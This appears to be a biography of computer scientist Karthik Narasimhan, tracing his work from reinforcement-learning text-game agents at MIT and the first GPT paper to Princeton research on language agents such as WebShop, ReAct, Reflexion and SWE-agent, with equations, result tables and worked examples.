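# Karthik Narasimhan: a professional biography

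## Doctoral work at MIT: learning language from rewards

Karthik Narasimhan is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies how machines can use language to make decisions. He is a co-author of the first GPT paper, and much of his later work concerns language agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions, sees their results and acts again until a task is done. In outline, his career runs:

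- 2012: bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering, Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- 2014: master's degree in computer science, MIT
- 2017: PhD, MIT, under Regina Barzilay
- 2017–18: visiting research scientist at OpenAI
- 2018: joins the Princeton faculty
- By December 2025: head of research at Sierra, a customer service company, while on sabbatical from Princeton

The first two dates come from *Grounding natural language with autonomous interaction* (2017), Princeton University's notice of a talk Narasimhan gave as a doctoral candidate. His Princeton faculty profile, *Karthik Narasimhan*, gives the dates of his doctorate and Princeton appointment, and his own web page lists the OpenAI and Sierra posts.

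Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using numerical rewards for good results instead of labelled examples. A program that learns chess this way plays games and adjusts according to whether it wins or loses, without seeing the right moves marked. Most language processing in the mid-2010s depended on texts that people had annotated by hand. A language model needs no annotation because it trains only to predict the next piece of a text, and people can then use it for other language tasks, but its training relates words only to other words. Narasimhan's doctoral work tried to use reinforcement learning to ground language, which means tying the meaning of words to things, actions and results in an environment. The idea was that if a program could earn its reward only by doing what a text called for, the reward should be enough to teach it what the text meant.

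### The text-game agent

A text-based game describes a place, accepts a typed command such as "go east", and describes what happens next. The player sees only these descriptions, not the underlying state of the game. Barzilay had earlier worked with S.R.K. Branavan and David Silver on a program that used the manual of the strategy game *Civilization* to play better, but that program had access to the game's full state. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) presented a program that played without such access. Tejas Kulkarni, then at MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, was an equal first author.

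Their agent has two parts. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes words in order and carries a memory forward from each to the next. Each word enters as a list of 20 numbers, random at the start of training. The network produces an output vector at every word, and the average of these vectors represents the whole description. The other part uses that average to score every verb and every object in the game at once. A command's score is the mean of its verb and object scores. The agent usually issues the highest-scoring command but sometimes issues a random one, so that it also tries commands it currently rates badly.

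The scores estimate a quantity written $Q(s,a)$: the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning starts from random values and improves them by the update

$$Q_{i+1}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \mid s,a\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, the maximum is the best score available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the occasions when the agent took $a$ in $s$. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts, and the team used 0.5. Because the scores come out of a network, nobody can overwrite one of them directly. Training instead adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between the current score and the right-hand side, the target.

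This example of one step uses the team's settings but invented scores. The quest text describes the player as hungry, and the player is in the bedroom, next to the kitchen. The network scores the verb "go" at 0.20. The agent goes to the kitchen, receives the −0.01 reward given for every unfinished step, and gets the kitchen's description, for which the highest-scoring verb is "eat" at 0.80. The target for "go" is then −0.01 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.39. The gap between the target and the original score is 0.19, its square is 0.0361, and the update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap.

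Now the agent eats the apple. That ends the game, so there is no future term, and the target for "eat" is the quest reward of about 1. Once the value of "eat" has risen from 0.80 to 1, the target for "go" back in the bedroom rises to 0.49, so the reward for eating the apple also raises the value of the earlier step that led to it. The values of the object words are updated in the same way. The updates also change the recurrent network and the word vectors, including those for "hungry" and "kitchen", and they are the only instruction in English that the agent gets.

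The team tested it on two games. They wrote the first, Home World, themselves. It has four rooms, a vocabulary of 84 words, and quests with deliberately awkward wording, such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". The second, Fantasy World, came from the developers of Evennia, an open-source toolkit for text games. It has a vocabulary of 1,340 words and up to 100 different descriptions of a single room. The quest was to cross a broken bridge, which takes at least five steps, with a 5% chance of falling. For comparison, the team ran an agent that chose at random and two that used the same kind of scoring network with cruder input. One received only a count of the words in the text (a "bag of words"), and the other a count of adjacent word pairs.

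| Agent | Home World quests completed | Fantasy World quests completed | Fantasy World average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 10% | 5% | – |
| Bag of words | 46% | 82% | −12.68 |
| Word pairs | 48% | 97% | −26.68 |
| Recurrent network | 100% | 96% | −11.33 |

The Home World result is the easier of the two to interpret. Swapping "sleepy" and "hungry" in the quest above changes the player's need but not the bag of words or the list of adjacent pairs. Both crude agents therefore receive identical input for opposite quests, which only the network that takes in word order can tell apart. The crude agents' completion rates, just under half, are close to what choosing randomly between the two needs would give.

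Fantasy World supports the method less firmly. In their introduction, Narasimhan and colleagues compare their agent's 96% completion rate with 82% for the bag-of-words agent and 5% for random play, but they report the word-pair agent's 97% only in the results section. Their agent earned more reward than the word-pair agent because it crossed the bridge in fewer steps, while the word-pair agent lost points by falling off. They also left out the game's harder quest, the search for a hidden tomb, because it required memory of earlier events and planning, which the agent lacked.

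The word vectors are better evidence of grounding. They started out random, but after training in Home World they clustered by room, with "pizza" and "kitchen" close to "hungry", though nobody had told the system that these words belong together. The trained recurrent network was also useful in a second house with the same rooms in a different arrangement, where an agent that started with it reached the best policy almost 20 rounds of training earlier than one that started from scratch.

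Text games became more widely accepted as a testbed after this paper, according to *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021). The survey also covers two weaknesses that apply to the paper. Early agents could issue only two-word commands, a verb and an object, and researchers tended to build their own games, which made their results hard to compare. Later tools addressed both problems. TextWorld generates games to specification, and Jericho gives agents access to dozens of games written for human players, including *Zork*.

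### Search, subgoals and maps

The next project applied the same learning method to a practical job. Information extraction turns prose into database entries, such as the number of people killed in a shooting. One article may give that number only as "a couple and four children", which a weak extractor will miss, while another outlet's report of the same event gives it as "six". In *Improving Information Extraction by Acquiring External Evidence with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Narasimhan, Yala and Barzilay left the extractor unchanged and trained an agent to look for easier articles. Adam Yala, then an MIT graduate student, described the idea in MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence system surfs web to improve its performance* as starting with "a very weak extractor" and finding data on the web to fit it.

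At each step the agent has the current values, the values from a newly retrieved article, the extractor's confidence in each, and a measure of how similar the two articles are. It accepts one of the new values, accepts all of them, rejects all of them or stops, and it picks the next web query from a set of templates, such as the headline plus "police" or "arrested". The reward is the change in accuracy at that step, summed over the fields of the database entry, minus a penalty of 0.001 per step to discourage long searches.

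The team had about 300 training articles for each of two subjects, mass shootings and food adulteration. Accuracy rose on all seven fields. The smallest gain was on the adulterated food (56.0% to 59.6%) and the largest on the city of a shooting (53.7% to 65.6%), with the number killed in between (69.7% to 77.6%). The team also calculated the accuracy that perfect choices would achieve with the same weak extractor, which was 71.8% for the city. The agent achieved between two-fifths and three-quarters of the possible improvement, depending on the field. It needed to make both kinds of choice, because an agent that controlled only the queries did worse than the plain extractor on six of the seven fields.

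EMNLP's *Best Paper Awards* (2016) lists this paper as one of two best papers at the 2016 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. The text-game paper had received an honorable mention at the same conference a year earlier, when two other papers won the award, as the programme chairs record in the proceedings of EMNLP (2015). Narasimhan's faculty profile at Princeton University groups the two honors together as "best paper awards/nominations".

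In the extraction work, accuracy on the city fell from 65.6% to 52.7% when the team rewarded the agent once at the end of a search instead of after every step. Late rewards make it hard to tell which action led to them, and if rewards are rare enough, the agent may never receive one. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem in a setting without language, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb down ladders and cross a room to a key before scoring anything, and the standard deep Q-network scored zero. Their system, h-DQN, splits the work between two networks. The upper one picks a subgoal, such as reaching the key or a ladder, and learns from the game's score. The lower one picks joystick moves and learns from an internal reward for reaching the current subgoal, so it can learn long before the first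 point is scored. After about 2.3 million steps of practice for the lower network and 2 million more for both together, the agent regularly took the key and opened a door, for around 400 points a game. It relied on a detector that the team had built by hand to pick out the objects in the scene, and they named automatic object discovery and a short-term memory among the pieces still missing for the whole game.

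Narasimhan returned to language with Michael Janner, working on spatial instructions like "Reach the cell above the westernmost rock". In *Representation Learning for Grounded Spatial Reasoning*, Janner, Narasimhan and Barzilay (2017) placed an agent on a 10-by-10 grid of grass and water and rewarded it for reaching the right cell. The network turns an instruction into a vector. Most of the vector becomes a small filter applied to every neighbourhood of the map, which suits phrases like "two cells to the left of". The remaining three numbers tilt the values of the whole map along its two axes, which suits "westernmost". On unseen maps, this cut the average distance between the predicted and true goals from 6.13 cells to 3.35 for instructions about the whole map, the 45% reduction reported in the abstract. For local instructions, the improvement over the best rival was proportionally larger,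 from 4.71 to 2.18. The system still failed on long instructions full of redundant detail and on chains of reference, such as a goal described relative to a horse that is itself described relative to a heart.

### The thesis and its limits

Narasimhan's 2017 thesis, *Grounding natural language with autonomous interaction*, combined the game agent and the extraction agent with a third project, which used text to help an agent learn to act. In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017) gave an agent written descriptions of a new game so that it could reuse what it had learned in an old one. Narasimhan argues in the thesis that rewards reduce the need for annotated text and that text reduces the need for new experience. He later described rewards in Princeton University's *Opening the Door to Our World* as "weak, delayed forms of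 supervision" and valued them because they free language research from its dependence on labels.

These projects only partly freed language learning from human annotation. In the extraction work, the reward is a change in accuracy, and computing accuracy requires database entries that people have already filled in. In the map work, paid online workers wrote more than 3,300 instructions for goals whose positions were already on record. The game work comes closest to avoiding annotation, since a game engine registers a finished quest without an annotator, but this limits the method to environments with a built-in scoring rule.

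Scale was the tighter limit, since the map instructions contain only 361 different words and the larger of the two text games 1,340. The game agent began with no English and had to learn every word from rewards. In Home World, it took roughly 2,500 practice games to learn a vocabulary of 84 words, and any word that never came up in play remained a list of random numbers. The transfer test did not cover such unseen words, because the second house reused the rooms of the first. An agent that could act on ordinary English would need to get most of its vocabulary from something other than rewards. One possible source was a language model trained on a large body of text, the subject of the GPT paper he worked on the following year.

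## The year at OpenAI and the faculty post at Princeton

Narasimhan spent 2017–18 as a visiting research scientist at OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company in San Francisco. The main documented result of that year is *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, a June 2018 paper he wrote with Alec Radford, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever. The paper addresses the same shortage of labelled text as his thesis. The thesis had used rewards to get around the shortage, while the OpenAI team trained its model mostly on ordinary books and used labels only at the end.

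In this two-stage method, called pre-training and fine-tuning, researchers train a model first on a large body of general text, then briefly on examples of one task. Earlier teams had applied it to text classification using LSTMs, the kind of network in Narasimhan's game agent. The OpenAI team used a transformer instead and tried the method on a much wider range of tasks.

### Pre-training on books

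The text came from BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. The team wanted long unbroken passages. Another corpus of about the same size had shuffled sentences, so a model could not learn from it how a sentence depends on what happened a page earlier.

Software first cuts the books into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

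$$L_1(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the text $\mathcal{U}$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens available to the model, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book reads "she poured the tea into a cup" and the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.05 at that point. The position adds log 0.05, about −3.0, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.40, the position adds about −0.9.

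The model was a transformer. At each of its 12 layers, every position drew directly on all the earlier ones, rather than on a running memory like an LSTM's, and the network computed from the text how much to draw on each. A mask hid the later positions, which would have revealed the token to be predicted. The team trained on passages of 512 tokens and went through the books 100 times. The vocabulary had roughly 40,000 tokens, far more than in either of Narasimhan's text games, and each token entered the network as 768 numbers. By the end of training, the model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens.

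### Fine-tuning on labelled tasks

For each task the team kept the whole pre-trained network and added one output layer, with weights $W_y$. This layer turns the network's final output for the last token, $h_l^m$, into a probability for each possible label $y$:

$$P(y \mid x^1, \ldots, x^m) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_l^m W_y)$$

Here $x^1, \ldots, x^m$ are the tokens of one example, and the softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fine-tuning then maximises a combined objective over the labelled dataset $\mathcal{C}$:

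$$L_3(\mathcal{C}) = L_2(\mathcal{C}) + \lambda L_1(\mathcal{C}), \qquad L_2(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x^1, \ldots, x^m)$$

$L_2$ measures how much probability the model gives to the correct labels. $L_1$ is the next-token objective again, now applied to the task's text, and the team gave it half weight ($\lambda = 0.5$). Three passes through the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

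The model takes a single sequence of tokens, but many tasks have several parts, so the team reformatted the inputs rather than redesign the network. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator token. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the passage and question once with each candidate answer and compared the scores. To judge how similar two sentences are, they ran the pair in both orders, since neither sentence naturally comes first, and added the outputs. The only new weights were the output layer and the vectors for the separators.

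### Results

The model set new records on nine of twelve datasets. The scores below are out of 100. Most are for accuracy, and the others are correlations or combined error scores.

| Dataset | Task | Previous best | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| RACE | Answer school exam questions on a passage | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| MultiNLI | Inference, several genres | 80.6 | 82.1 |
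| SNLI | Inference, image captions | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| SciTail | Inference, science exams | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| QNLI | Inference, Wikipedia | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| RTE | Inference, news | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| QQP | Matching questions from Quora | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| MRPC | Paraphrases in news | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
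| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 |

Groups of five or nine models voting together had set some of the older records, including those on RACE and SNLI, and the new model beat them alone. It fell furthest short on RTE, which has only 2,490 examples. Radford and colleagues suggested that training on several tasks at once might help there, but they had not tried it.

The team removed parts of the method to find out where the gains came from, comparing average scores on eight of the datasets. The full method averaged 74.7. Without pre-training, the same network averaged 59.9, and its score on sentence similarity fell from 82.0 to 30.9. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM gave an average of 69.1, but the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so the test does not separate the effect of the network's design from that of its depth. Dropping the next-token term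 during fine-tuning raised the average slightly, to 75.0. The term helped on the larger datasets and hurt on most of the smaller ones.

Another experiment tested the model without fine-tuning. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, the team appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For exam questions, they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. Performance with these methods rose steadily during pre-training, which suggested that a model could learn parts of a task just by getting better at predicting text.

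This minor experiment was closer than the main results to how people now use such models. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, a blog post that follows Radford's papers in order, explains that next-token prediction was originally a way to learn reusable representations, and describes the discovery of its wider uses as gradual and "somewhat accidental". The name GPT comes from the paper's term "generative pre-training", though the paper does not contain the acronym. The method led to OpenAI's later GPT models and to ChatGPT.

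### Narasimhan's part in the paper

The paper lists Radford first and Narasimhan second, with no account of who did what. The Boston Globe's *How a couple of Olin College students* (2023) calls Radford the lead author and reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, credited him with the initial breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Narasimhan's Princeton faculty profile describes him as "contributing to the GPT language model", while the university's *AI at Princeton* (2024) calls him "co-inventor of GPT". The first description would be true of any co-author. The second may also be fair, but nothing on record shows which ideas or experiments were his.

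Narasimhan's own summaries describe the paper but not his share of it. On Snorkel AI's website, he credits GPT with introducing "the idea of solving NLP [natural language processing] tasks through token prediction". That description fits the experiment without fine-tuning better than the nine records, for which the model chose among labels using an added output layer.

### Appointment, teaching and promotion

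Narasimhan had secured his next job before the paper came out. Princeton University's *Board approves five faculty appointments* (2017), dated 5 December, announced his appointment as an assistant professor of computer science from autumn 2018 and listed his subjects as language grounding and deep reinforcement learning.

In spring 2019 he taught a Princeton University seminar on generating accurate and fluent text, in which each student did a research project. That autumn he taught COS 484, a course on natural language processing, with Danqi Chen, who had just joined the department from Stanford (Princeton University, *COS 484*, 2019). By spring 2021 they were also teaching a graduate version, COS 584, with joint lectures. In Princeton Engineering's *Junior faculty awards recognize outstanding teaching and research* (May 2022), Jennifer Rexford, then chair of computer science, said that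 the language classes Narasimhan started "have attracted huge interest at the undergrad as well as graduate levels". In April 2023 he returned to COS 484 to give a guest lecture on grounding, less than two weeks after the class had covered GPT-3 and GPT-4. Princeton University's *COS 484* (2024) lists him as the instructor for spring 2024.

He also led the Princeton Natural Language Processing group with Chen and Sanjeev Arora. Chen had helped develop RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model. Arora became director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university initiative on large language models, when it opened in September 2023.

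Narasimhan was still an assistant professor on 9 June 2023, according to Waters's *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing* (2023). By February 2025, his Princeton University profile listed him as an associate professor on leave, so he was promoted at some point in those 20 months. An older homepage of his still listed him as an assistant professor in May 2024, but he may not have updated it.

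### The 2019 interview and the limits of text

In March 2019, nine months after the GPT paper, Narasimhan described his research aims in an interview with Princeton University. He asked why machines could not "read manuals, wikis, and other literature" to learn about an environment, as people do, instead of learning everything by trial and error. He wanted them to learn from both text and interaction.

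He argued that "it is not enough to learn just from textual corpora", even for a concept as simple as a cup. The meaning of "cup", he said, includes a cup's shape and colour, its ability to hold liquid, and the fact that someone can hold it or break it. He thought a system would understand language better if it could also take in images and other signals and act on its surroundings.

The GPT paper gives some reason to think Narasimhan underrated how much a model can learn from text. Its model was trained only on text, yet pre-training on books raised its average score by nearly 15 points. After fine-tuning, it chose the right ending for a story 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and this task requires some knowledge of how ordinary events unfold. Much of what Narasimhan listed about cups also appears in print. Novels often describe cups that hold tea and break when someone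 drops them, and a model cannot predict such sentences well without representing those facts in some form.

However, all twelve datasets consist of text, and scores on them do not measure whether a system could find a cup in a photograph or lift one without crushing it. Those abilities involve the visual and tactile parts of meaning that Narasimhan had in mind. The nine records also depended on labelled examples, so they do not show what a system can learn from raw text alone.

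How far his claim holds depends on the task. In the same interview, Narasimhan said he wanted representations of language suited to a particular task, and gave as examples a robot following instructions and an agent playing a text adventure. A text adventure presents its whole world in words, so a model trained on books starts with most of the vocabulary that his earlier agent had to learn from rewards. A robot picking up a cup needs that cup's weight and the position of its handle, which no book contains. GPT's results therefore weaken his claim considerably for language tasks but barely for physical ones.

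The interviewer also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Narasimhan loosely defined as a machine that can equal humans at any physical or intellectual task. He expected it to be "more of an evolving goal", because people would set new targets as machines improved. He compared it to the Turing test, which asks whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. Google Assistant could already phone businesses to book appointments, which he thought passed the test in some sense. Yet many problems in language understanding remained, including some that researchers had not noticed before. He was more interested in machines that do what people cannot than in machines that match them, and gave the example of systems that find unknown chemical reaction pathways.

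### Honours and the CAREER project

Waters and Princeton Engineering between them record these honours from his years as an assistant professor:

| Year | Honour | Giver | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Commendation for outstanding teaching | Princeton's engineering school | Recognition of teaching |
| 2019 | Amazon Research Award | Amazon | Research |
| 2019 | Schmidt DataX Fund award | Princeton | Research |
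| 2019 | Project X award | Princeton's engineering school | Research, from the school's innovation fund |
| 2022 | Google Research Scholar Award | Google | Research |
| 2022 | Howard B. Wentz, Jr. Junior Faculty Award | Princeton's engineering school | $50,000 for research, in recognition of early-career research and teaching |
| 2023 | CAREER Award | US National Science Foundation | About $600,000 over five years for the project described below |
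| 2023 | Grainger Foundation grant | US National Academy of Engineering | Research |

The CAREER programme supports early-career academics who could become role models in research and education. Its minimum award is $400,000, according to Princeton Engineering's *Seven engineering faculty members receive NSF CAREER awards*, which lists Narasimhan's project as "Reading to learn: Language-guided machine learning".

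In the project, Narasimhan took up the question about manuals from the 2019 interview. He proposed to build models that draw on written sources while learning a task, so that they need less human effort to train and work better with people. He had tried a small version of this in his thesis by giving an agent written descriptions of a new game. By 2023 he could start from language models already trained on far more text than any manual contains, and he and his students were using them to choose actions.

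## Language agents built with Princeton students

The MIT text-game agent had to learn its English from rewards. At Princeton, Narasimhan and his students again studied how a machine can act by using language, but now with models already trained on large amounts of text. Shunyu Yao did most of this work among the students. CALM (2020), on which Yao was first author, comes right after the MIT agent in Narasimhan's own list of language agents. It still played text games, but a language model proposed the commands. By 2022 the group had moved from text games to the web.

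### WebShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop and stocked it with 1.18 million products from Amazon. Howard Chen was an equal first author with Yao. Online workers wrote 12,087 instructions, each describing something to buy. The agent receives one instruction and can either type a search or click a button on the page, such as a product title, a colour or "Buy". Buying ends the task and produces a reward between 0 and 1:

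$$r = t \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

$A$ is the number of attributes requested in the instruction, such as "waterproof", and $a$ is how many of them the chosen product has. $O$ and $o$ are the same counts for options, such as size or colour. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $t$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter, even if the attributes match.

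One instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. If the shop's records treat the drawers as an attribute and the finish as an option, an agent that buys a black nightstand with drawers for $120 meets two of the three requirements and gets a reward of 0.67. Only a reward of 1 counts as a success. Software calculates the reward from records that the agent cannot see, so nobody has to judge each purchase.

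The main agent used two pre-trained language models, one to write search queries and one to choose buttons. The team fine-tuned both on 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions. On 500 test instructions, this agent succeeded 29.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best human shoppers and 9.6% for a simple rule that searched for the exact words of the instruction and bought the first result. Most of the difficulty came after the search. A program with access to the hidden records succeeded 85.4% of the time when it chose from the simple rule's search results.

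Reinforcement learning, Narasimhan's main tool at MIT, added little here. Adding it after training on the recorded sessions raised the agent's average reward from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but its success rate fell slightly to 28.7% because it explored less and picked options less carefully. An agent trained with reinforcement learning but without the sessions did worse than the simple rule. Pre-training mattered far more, as the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds when the button-choosing model started from random weights.

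The team also tested the agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, with 100 instructions and no further training. The agent trained only on recorded sessions succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 19% and 7% for the simple rule.

### ReAct

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built the next agent from PaLM, a Google language model, without training it further. Yao led the work during an internship at Google. The team put a few examples of people solving similar tasks into the prompt, and the model continued the pattern on a new task.

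Two ways of prompting a model already existed. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it cannot look anything up, so an invented fact early on can spoil everything after it. In the other, the model issues actions and receives results without writing any reasoning. ReAct combines them. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions available in the environment and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from

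$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is called a thought. It only adds to the text that the model uses to choose its next step, and changes nothing in the shop or the game.

In the nightstand example, the instruction, the first search and the name of the colour button come from the paper, and the rest is invented for illustration.

1. The model writes the thought that it needs a nightstand with drawers, in nickel, under $140. It then searches for "nightstand drawers", and the shop returns a page of products.
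2. It writes that the second product costs $120 and comes in several finishes, and clicks on it. The shop returns the product's page, with buttons for "black" and "modern-nickel-white".
3. It writes that "modern-nickel-white" fits the request for a nickel finish, and clicks that button.
4. It writes that the product now meets every requirement, and clicks "Buy".

The third thought connects a customer's wording to a shop's label, which had been the hardest part for the WebShop agents. In long tasks like this one, the model can skip the thought when the next step is obvious.

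The team tested ReAct on WebShop and three other benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a lamp and examining a piece of paper under it. FEVER tests whether an agent can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The "actions only" agent's prompt had the same examples as ReAct's, with the thoughts removed.

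| Benchmark | ReAct | Actions only | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71% | 45% | 37% (BUTLER, trained on expert play) |
| WebShop | 40.0% | 30.1% | 29.1% (trained on recorded sessions) |
| FEVER | 60.9% | 58.9% | 56.3% (chain of thought) |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 25.7% | 29.4% (chain of thought) |

The ALFWorld figures are from each method's best run. ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts, and even its worst run, at 48%, beat the best runs of the other two methods. BUTLER had trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of chore, while ReAct had two examples.

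The gains on questions of fact were much smaller, and on HotpotQA chain-of-thought prompting did slightly better than ReAct. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 of the answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The two methods worked best together. When ReAct ran out of steps, the team took a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%. Systems trained specifically for that benchmark scored 67.5%.

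*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct performs well on tasks like ALFWorld because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the task being tested, not because it mixes thoughts with actions. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. In the original experiment, however, the actions-only agent had the same examples and did much worse, so resemblance alone cannot explain that gap. It could still explain why both agents did as well as they did, because the ReAct team wrote separate examples for each of the six types of chore. The criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the ALFWorld gains would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

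### Tree of Thoughts, Reflexion and CoALA

A ReAct agent follows a single line of reasoning, and a bad first step can ruin it. Yao's next project addressed this problem in puzzles such as the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several first steps and rate the numbers left after each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Their program kept the five most promising and repeated the process for the next step. This solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for chain-of-thought prompting. Part of the gain came from making more attempts, since at least one of 100 chain-of-thought attempts was right in 49% of the games.

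Reflexion lets an agent learn from a failed attempt without changing its weights. Its lead author, Noah Shinn, was at Northeastern University, and Yao and Narasimhan were co-authors. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model write a short note after each failure about what had gone wrong, and added the latest notes to the prompt for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of retries, while the same agent without them stopped improving after six or seven. These scores are not comparable with ReAct's 71%, because that agent had only one attempt at each game. The method needs a task that the agent can safely restart and some way to detect failure, which in ALFWorld was a hand-written rule that caught repeated actions and runs of more than 30 steps. Developers still use Reflexion; *Increasing Resilience of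 Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines it with ReAct and keeps up to three notes.

By 2023 there were many such agents, and their designers used different words for similar parts. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a common description that borrows from older AI programs that modelled human thinking. Theodore Sumers and Yao were equal first authors. CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and the loop in which it decides what to do. Working memory holds the current situation, and long-term memory holds past experiences, facts and skills. Actions can be external, like clicking a button, or internal, like writing a thought or saving a note. The paper has no experiment, so its value depends on whether other researchers find the scheme useful. *The Missing Knowledge Layer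 in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls it the standard reference on agent memory, but objects that CoALA has no separate rules for updating facts and experiences. In its view, a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of one conversation should usually fade.

### SWE-bench

The group's best-known benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a model can fix real software. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang were its equal first authors, and Yang had also worked on WebShop. Its material comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users who find a bug or want a feature post a description called an issue. Programmers with a solution submit a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code.

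The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs for checking that the code works. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix. This produced 2,294 tasks, each from a pull request where everything installed and ran properly and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

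The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests, and must produce its own changes. Software applies the changes and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with others (typically about 50) that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. Because scoring is based on tests, a solution can differ completely from the programmer's and still count.

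Claude 2, the best of the first models tested, resolved 1.96% of the issues, and GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. An average project had 438,000 lines of code, far too much to fit in a model's input, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue. With a typical limit on length, it picked none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Poor search was only part of the problem, because Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the team gave it exactly the files that the programmer had edited.

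### SWE-agent

In those first tests, the model had to write its fix in one go, without opening another file or running the code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let it work in steps, using ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions. The paper's main idea was that a model needs different software from a person. A programmer can ignore most of a long page, but a model has to process every word, and irrelevant text makes its answers worse.

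They called the commands and responses that connect the model to the computer an agent-computer interface. Theirs has a few simple commands:

- **Search** lists the places where a word appears. If there are more than 50, it asks for a narrower search.
- **Open** shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file and states how many lines lie above and below.
- **Edit** replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If the change contains a basic coding error, the system rejects it and explains why.

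The system also shortens older results to a single line each, keeping only the last five in full. In one of the paper's examples, the agent opens a 3,093-line file, finds a faulty condition and replaces lines 404 to 407 in a single step.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench. The best earlier score was 3.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 1.31% with the one-go method. To separate the effect of the interface from that of working in steps, the team compared SWE-agent with an agent that used an ordinary Linux command line. On a subset of 300 tasks, SWE-agent solved 18.0% and the command-line agent 11.0%, both with a worked example in the prompt. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, 10.7 percentage points, because it uses a command-line agent without a worked example for comparison.

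The team's other experiments support the idea that people and models need different tools. A search tool modelled on those in ordinary code editors, which shows one result at a time, lowered the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% achieved with no special search tool. The agent tended to go through every result until it ran out of money or space. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the score to 12.7%.

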